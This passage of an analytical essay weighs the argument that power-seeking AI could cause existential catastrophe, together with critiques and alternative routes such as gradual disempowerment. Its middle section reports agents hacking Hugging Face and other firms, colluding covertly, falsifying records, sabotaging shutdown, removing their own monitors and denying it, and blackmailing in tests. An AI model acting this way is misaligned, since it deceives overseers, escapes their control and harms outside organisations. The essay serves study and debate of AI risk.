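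Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, and would add a percentage point or two. To test for the other biases, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against those biases, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. But he is right that using fewer premises can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many things have to happen.

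Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Carlsmith's own account partly supports their view. With low and high values for each premise, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also notes that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who already worry about AI. His calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for informing a government about the size of the risk.

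### Possible, likely or likeliest

People often conflate three claims: that misalignment could cause an existential catastrophe, that it probably will, and that it is more likely to do so than anything else. Carlsmith makes a good case that it could. He doesn't say that it probably will, but even a 5% or 10% chance of such a catastrophe would be alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares say it probably will if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

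Carlsmith calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, a category that leaves out anything people might do on purpose. His estimate also excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. He doesn't try to show that misalignment is the most likely route to catastrophe.

The case for ranking misalignment first starts from the idea that a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are. Nuclear contamination is also hard to contain, but, as Carlsmith puts it, the contamination isn't trying to spread. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, attacks and oppression that people might bring about with AI as a tool, but they consider a system that can permanently take power a greater and less reversible danger.

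Misalignment is also a risk for every developer, including the most careful. Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm and has access to a capable enough system. But a developer with good intentions and good security could still train a misaligned system, because nobody yet knows how to align very advanced AI reliably. If the cautious developers stopped, the others could continue and face the same problem.

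A misaligned system could cause human extinction without anyone intending it, as a side effect of pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with people. Deliberate attempts to end civilisation are limited by how few people want to do so.

These are good reasons to take misalignment seriously, but none is unique to it. A dictator with an obedient AGI would also resist correction, and a race between companies or countries can end in a disaster that nobody wanted. Misalignment is unusual in that the opponent is intelligent and no human intends the harm. The first reason also concerns how bad a failure would be more than how often one would occur. Concluding that misalignment is the most likely route also requires estimating the chance that each of the other routes ends in a permanent loss.

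### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole argument rests on a mistaken view of how technologies gain influence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining under human control. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero learned to play Go in hours by competing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice safe.

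In a separate argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. The usual response to AI risk is to assume that very capable systems will gain power and try to give them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping the systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They also expect that a system will have to work well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider.

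The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users determine its pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a new prediction tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for an institution to adopt it. AI companies matter most because they are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and free to use their newest models to build the next ones. In this scenario, systems could become extremely capable before the rest of the economy had finished adopting the previous generation.

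The two sides also disagree about whether superintelligence is a useful idea. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no single scale, and that people using AI tools become more capable along with the tools. The AI Futures Project answers that size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer but thinner than a person, yet a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. This seems to be a sound defense of the term, but it doesn't settle whether a superintelligent system could escape control.

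In a September 2025 defence in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said their case on safety doesn't depend on slow adoption. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They don't think self-improvement would change this, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, and better technical design cannot remove them. Byrnes reached nearly the opposite conclusion about brain-like AGI. He expected any restrictions tight enough to make it safe would also make it useless.

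Their later paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), narrows the disagreement. It points out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse, they therefore rely on resilience rather than slow adoption, such as finding software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic biology. The same reasoning seems to apply to misalignment, because a system that broke into other computers to run copies of itself wouldn't have to wait for anyone to redesign a factory. Slow adoption would still limit how much infrastructure such a system could take over, but most of the protection would have to come from control.

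In a 2026 note on Anthropic's measurements of how much research its models do, Narayanan predicts that people will remain a bottleneck, handling the work between tasks, which nobody can fully specify. He welcomes this because it leaves enough places for human oversight. But he warns that control could fail under full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people in the process, and he suggests regulating it directly. He doesn't think Anthropic's figures show that it is close. The AI Futures Project expects it within years, so the two sides disagree largely about whether it will happen and whether people could still constrain the resulting systems.

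In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects AI's effects to take decades. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to him and Kapoor, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Both sides expect a gradual start, so gradual progress so far is weak evidence for either view.

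The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the argument at an earlier step. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models won't be enough, and that self-improvement is an old science-fiction idea. If he is right, Bostrom's version and Yudkowsky and Soares's warning have nothing to apply to, because both are about superintelligence. His objection doesn't refute Carlsmith's version, which needs only systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power.

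### Signs that alignment is easier than feared

A common worry was that a machine would follow its instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas. Language models turned out to be good at working out what people mean, and training has made them far more cooperative than GPT-3 was. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system without common sense would fail its early tests. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a 2023 forum post, cited President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that governments would take the danger seriously. It suggested that some problems, perhaps including systems that hide their real goals, might not need special effort from people worried about AI risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens this evidence.

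Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. Early tests would catch an incompetent system, but a competent one that wanted to be trusted would have a reason to pass them. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. They argue that the hardest problems may appear only once systems are so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

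If that is true, we can learn little about more capable systems from either good or bad behaviour today. Anyone who counts present misbehaviour as evidence of danger should count present cooperation as at least some evidence of safety. In Carlsmith's calculation, that evidence would mainly affect the premise that alignment is much harder than building something that looks safe. Lowering the probability of that premise from 40% to 10% would reduce the final estimate to 1.3%, which is much smaller but still a large risk for a catastrophe of this size.

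### Many tools instead of one agent

Critics also object that the argument assumes AI will be a single mind pursuing one fixed goal. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that advanced AI might instead consist of many specialised services, each doing a limited job. None of these services would need a goal beyond its own job.

Carlsmith wrote his version partly with this in mind. He requires only that thinking of a system as a planner predicts its behaviour, as it does for a person who books a flight to New York and gets up early to pack. The system doesn't have to maximise anything, plan all the time, or keep the same goals in every situation, and it could be made up of several systems that don't plan individually. He still gives a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build planners, mostly because of the possibility Drexler raises.

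The objection still has some force, because planning alone doesn't make power useful. An agent whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet this afternoon has little use for money or allies next year, and no reason to behave well for months while waiting for a chance to take control. Systems have the most reason to seek power when their goals are long-lasting and hard to satisfy. Carlsmith lists confusion about ideas like agency among the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead. But developers have commercial reasons to build agents that can run a project for months with little supervision, and such agents would be closer to the planners he describes than to Drexler's services.

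## What tests and incidents show about misaligned behaviour

Carlsmith made his argument in 2021, before anyone could buy an agent that worked for days unsupervised. Companies now have such agents, and in 2026 several disclosed that theirs had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents and a growing number of experiments bear mostly on the middle steps of his argument, which concern whether training gives systems goals that nobody chose and whether the systems then seek access and resources they weren't offered. They are much weaker evidence about the last steps, in which the damage grows until people can't reverse it.

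### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

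OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards on its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone and offline. Most of those that later caused trouble were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

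Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but some had found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

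Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they set out to fool the grader. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. When one found a way into Hugging Face, about 700 joined the attack, mostly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks days earlier by handing in the flag.

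The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database among what they reached, and notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Agents then went back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator control of a research cluster by July 19. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who dealt with the first security problems in July did not know how significant this was.

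Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they go. They found strong evidence that agents knew nobody had authorised the attack. One noted that it was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents raised ethical doubts but rarely acted on them. A few refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but a second agent, which had probably joined the break-in itself, vetoed this as social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of what they did. These were small trials, and the agents said they meant to fool the grader, not people.

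The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

Even so, this is the best evidence yet for the premise that systems seek power as a means to other ends. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier judged that 66 had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The attack also weakens the objection that an agent with a small, short-lived goal has no use for allies or resources. Passing one test is a small goal, but agents with days to spend and no honest way to pass found a use for both. The evidence on self-preservation is less alarming, since some agents gave up their own runs to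 help the others, though that willingness may make a group harder to stop.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: cheating to earn a higher score (reward hacking), persisting at tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting other agents' goals. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced the cheating. This supports the premise that developers can't choose a system's goals exactly, since OpenAI rewarded high scores and got agents that would break into another company to earn them.

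Other findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without aligning it. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards in both estimates, and it made them with hindsight. The monitoring also depends on reading models' reasoning, which may be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour.

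### Attacks on targets that agents took for fakes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure from OpenAI's. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that provided the test environment.

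Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, realised it was real, and stopped.

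Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems right for the research model, whose false belief came from Anthropic, but it fits Opus less well. Anthropic says that models that recognised a system as real and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge, but its account of the individual runs describes this reasoning in only two of the four. Anthropic also says that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

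Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and altered them after a similar error. Irregular called the error the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. It also said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment used for tests. Meta blamed the configuration and promised a full account once it had the facts. In its initial statement, Meta did not say what the model took its target to be, which matters most for judging alignment.

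Deception played a larger part in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Agents took unauthorised action on the open internet in 10 of its 122 evaluations, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*. The institute counted 19 incidents and linked almost all of them to Mythos 5, which had not been explicitly told to deceive anyone but invented online identities and tried to persuade real software maintainers to approve malicious code.

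### OpenAI's list

In early September, researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly listed 19 cases. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

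One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it, after repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. Another spent a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote themselves notes to hide mistakes from users. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes some notes with instructions to invent missing data.

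Training may encourage such behaviour. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program rewards any cheating it doesn't detect, which makes the same cheat more likely. The list can't show how common these behaviours are, because OpenAI chooses cases for what can be learned from them. It gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

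Two cases from October bear more directly on whether systems resist oversight. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post in the workplace chat while searching it. When the safety monitor on its job stalled, the agent decided that this rule didn't cover safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. In the other, a user asked an agent running on Astra to copy part of another program. The agent removed its own monitor to match the original, although another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that neither run triggered an automatic stop.

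### How good and bad behaviour spread

Incidents seldom reveal which of several causes mattered, so researchers have tried to reproduce some of the same behaviour in experiments. Some of these experiments show that training a model to behave badly in one subject can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, suggesting for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider effect disappeared. The first trained model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write insecure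 code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in late 2025 with reward hacking, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training, and then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. If this holds for newer models, a developer whose graders can be cheated risks training a model that also misbehaves in other ways.

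Good behaviour learned in one situation can also carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, a rather different situation from giving advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

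That last result fits a judgement by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that developers can do better, at least on older models, by teaching reasons as well as examples. But Lindsey, writing months later at the same company, still regarded poor generalisation as common. Together, the findings and Lindsey's judgement support the premise that alignment is hard more than the stronger claim that it is impossible. They also give developers reason to distrust a good score on any test that resembles the training.

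Shutdown experiments help test the premise that AI systems will protect themselves. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini in 12, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the test complied, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded these models for getting around obstacles. If so, the sabotage was a way to finish the problems and not an attempt at self-preservation.

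In simulated scenarios, models have behaved more dramatically, including by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Researchers design such scenarios to put models under pressure, so the results show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary work.

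### Which systems knew

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether these cases count as misalignment depends on what each system knew. A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, gives investigators some evidence of this, but it can leave out what actually caused the model's behaviour.

| Case | What the system knew | What people did wrong | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Agents often wrote that it was outside their task | Set tasks that may have had no solution, and did not monitor the runs | Misalignment, with careless testing |
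| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real, and continued | Told it there was no internet access when there was | A mistake that became misalignment in at least some runs |
| Claude Mythos 5's software package | It suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it | The same | Unclear |
| Anthropic's research model | It thought the target was simulated, and stopped on learning otherwise | The same | Mistake |
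| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not established | Left the internet connected | Undecided |
| Astra's removed monitor | It had an instruction to keep the monitor, and denied removing it | Did not enforce monitoring on the programs that agents launch | Misalignment, with an unknown motive |

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. A person who wants to win and is told that nothing is real may not look hard for evidence to the contrary, and a model trained to win might develop the same habit. Anthropic thinks Mythos went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

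Careless testing and misalignment can both help explain the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's impossible tasks and missing monitors gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to attack, but some agents in the same position declined. None of these cases shows a system that behaved well for months while it waited for a chance to take control, which is what worries Yudkowsky most. Such a system would also be the least likely to appear on a list of incidents.

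### Over-persistence or a warning

OpenAI has suggested that the October agents may have shown "benign" over-persistence, meaning that they went too far in trying to complete the job, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An earlier case gives the idea some support. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

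Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had already given a reason why a harmless motive may be little comfort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a swarm no more misaligned than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall short of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards don't keep up. OpenAI doesn't dispute the general point and calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

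Amodei's argument doesn't depend on the agents having meant harm, so both he and OpenAI could be right. The motive still matters because it affects which remedies will work. An agent that is merely over-persistent should stop if it has an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and OpenAI is now training models to report this. An agent that tends to evade oversight might learn to report impossible tasks but keep disabling monitors.

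OpenAI plans three kinds of test to find out whether its agents are over-persistent or are evading oversight, Help Net Security reports. The first uses pairs of evaluations, which might give an agent the same job twice, with a safety monitor blocking it in one version and ordinary software blocking it in the other. An over-persistent agent should remove both about equally often, while one that evades oversight should remove the monitor more often, perhaps even when the monitor isn't blocking it. OpenAI will also rerun agents from the point where they made their decision, to see whether they usually choose the same thing. Finally, it will examine models' internal activations, which might reveal whether Astra represented its denial as false when it made it. This may be difficult for the Hugging Face attack, because by August OpenAI had blocked access to the research model responsible, even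 for its own researchers.

None of these tests settles whether Amodei is right about more capable systems. To find out, developers would have to give successive models the same impossible tasks under the same safeguards, and record how often each model broke the rules and how much harm it could have done. His warning would be much weaker if violations became rarer faster than their potential harm grew.

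## Other routes to catastrophe and how experts weigh them

Solving intent alignment wouldn't settle whose intentions AI systems serve, or how many principals compete. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AGI strong enough to dominate humanity would be just as strong if it obeyed orders. The people in charge of it would therefore have more power than any existing technology can give, and they might use that power to seize control of a country or the world. Humanity could also lose control without anyone trying to take it, if millions of people and companies each had good reasons to leave a few more decisions to machines.

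### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that second kind of loss might happen. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, the paper argues, is that none of these systems can run without human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

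In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people can afford to buy things because others pay for their work. If AI did most work more cheaply, wages would fall to almost nothing. Most people would then lose their say over what the economy produces, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. A company that insisted on human oversight would fall behind rivals that didn't. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make people more dependent on the machines.

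Governments have similar reasons to care about their citizens, who pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States that live on oil revenue depend less on the public, and their rulers can stay in power by sharing the money with elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also depend less on its public. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Intent alignment would make this problem worse, because machines doing the officers' job would obey the order.

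The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems came to write, spread and act on ideas, an ideology could flourish while harming every human.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep one another in check, because using one to fix a problem in another can just shift the problem. If the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, nobody would starve, but people would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

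In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide very little. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing their art than they used to but little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford food. Either outcome could occur even if each AI system follows its instructions, so the paper says that aligning individual systems isn't enough.

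The evidence for this is uneven. Oil states show that rulers listen less when they need their citizens less, but no society has yet stopped needing human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash or a political revolt could interrupt that progress.

### Many actors and many systems

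In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger had already objected that technical safety research mostly studied one person giving tasks to one AI system. They expected any such arrangement to be short-lived. Outsiders would want some control over a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rivals would try to build their own. Soon many people would be giving orders to many systems, and nobody would have planned the combined effects.

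Critch and Krueger don't predict whether people would cope. One reason for hope is that governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. A less encouraging example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms from competing firms reacted to one another and, according to *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

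Critch and Russell also tell a story about a slower failure. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and later of engineers. Fully automated companies are faster and cheaper, so firms that keep human staff go out of business. In time, automated mining, building, freight and manufacturing companies trade mainly with one another, in a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. Living standards rise at first. By the time people agree that the web has stopped serving them, they rely on it for their basic needs and can't shut it down without hardship or war, so it keeps using up farmland and drinking water.

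Critch told versions of this story in an earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Aligning or closing one company might likewise change little, so he wants weaker competitive pressure as well as better-aligned systems.

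He also gives a military example in which two countries each set up an automated system to answer any attack with total destruction, and one system malfunctions. More reliable sensors or less distrust between the countries would make such a war less likely.

These stories show how competition could lead to catastrophe even when individuals are careful, but the production web doesn't quite show that this could happen with aligned AI. In that story, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so the systems running them are arguably misaligned. Critics asked why an aligned company couldn't automate just as fully, produce just as efficiently, and still spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished.

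### Would aligned systems warn us?

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, raised a similar objection in a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose developers can align AI systems with individual people at little extra cost. Before accepting a new way of running a company or a country, its leaders could ask their AI systems where it would lead. If the answer was that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else. Self-interest would be enough to motivate them, so they wouldn't need to be public-spirited or coordinate with anyone.

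*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this reply. Wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies, and their AI systems could invest the income for them. Governments could tax any money that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. For everyone to lose power, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most important countries would have to let themselves be pushed aside while truthful, superhumanly capable advisers told them what was happening. These people would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes bargains easier to keep, and a gradual loss would leave time to react. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

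One of the paper's authors replied in the forum discussion that companies and governments deploy most AI systems and will align them with the institution. The author added that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. An AI adviser to a government might conclude that the government needed radical reform and still refuse to help anyone weaken it. Another author thought the outcome would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. If coordination were difficult, people might recognize the danger and still fail to avoid it.

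Byrnes partly agreed with both sides. He could see that people who don't want a disaster would act on a warning. But he also suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", the idea that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences doesn't make its owner wiser. He gave the example of officials using AI systems in the early months of COVID-19. If half had asked how to allow more testing, and the other half had asked how to follow the rules to the letter and avoid embarrassment, testing might well have stayed illegal.

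*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a similar scenario as its best case for the theory. In it, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies that sell truthful ones lose customers. People who notice the problem have to use the same flawed systems to keep up. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and the essay argues that AI is unlikely to stay that way because millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment.

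The reply is a convincing argument that some people would keep their power, but a much weaker one that everyone else would. A truthful adviser can tell a redundant worker that she is losing her influence without giving her any way to keep it. Most people could then lose control of the future to a small number of owners and officials without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds this far more believable than a future in which nobody is left in charge.

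### Why shares of risk depend on the counting

How misalignment ranks against these other routes depends on how the routes are grouped. A participant in the forum discussion put roughly 40% on gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy combined, and only about 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI once developers had taken precautions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* separates gradual disempowerment from concentration of power, and so ranks it far below misalignment. The two sources may therefore disagree less than their rankings suggest.

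Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the usual categories leave out what he considers the normal case. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly because they gain from doing so and other people bear most of the risk. He objects that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the result, while "misuse" suggests someone intended harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some chance of it in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural" in this way, like climate change.

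Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only had to be more careful, when competition was pushing them to be less careful.

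Byrnes wanted to keep a word for an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, because newcomers tend to assume he is talking about terrorists. But he agreed that some catastrophes are neither accidents nor misuse. Two countries might each tell an AGI to win a war, and the fighting might kill everyone, even though both systems followed their instructions and neither country meant to end humanity. Rob Bensinger of MIRI would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AGI, since the dictator's plans made no difference to the result.

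Some of this is a quarrel about vocabulary, but it affects any attempt to add up the risks. Suppose a company is racing a competitor and releases a system that it believes has a 2% chance of escaping control. The system escapes and civilisation collapses. DeepMind's scheme would class this as misalignment and Byrnes would call it an accident. Krueger would call it structural. Critch and Russell sort risks by who was responsible and what they expected, so they would file it under "willful indifference", their term for harm that the creators foresaw but didn't intend. The law offers still finer grades, which a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists:

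- **Intent:** the person meant to cause the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew there was a chance of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

On that scale the company was reckless.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. Someone worried about avalanches can study the hikers who might set one off or the steepness of the trails. On this view, one can sensibly ask how much a gentler trail would help, but not what proportion of avalanches are "steepness avalanches". This seems right, and it counts against treating Krueger's "large majority" as a measurement, though he may well be correct that bad incentives contribute to most of the ways AI could go wrong.

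### What experts expect

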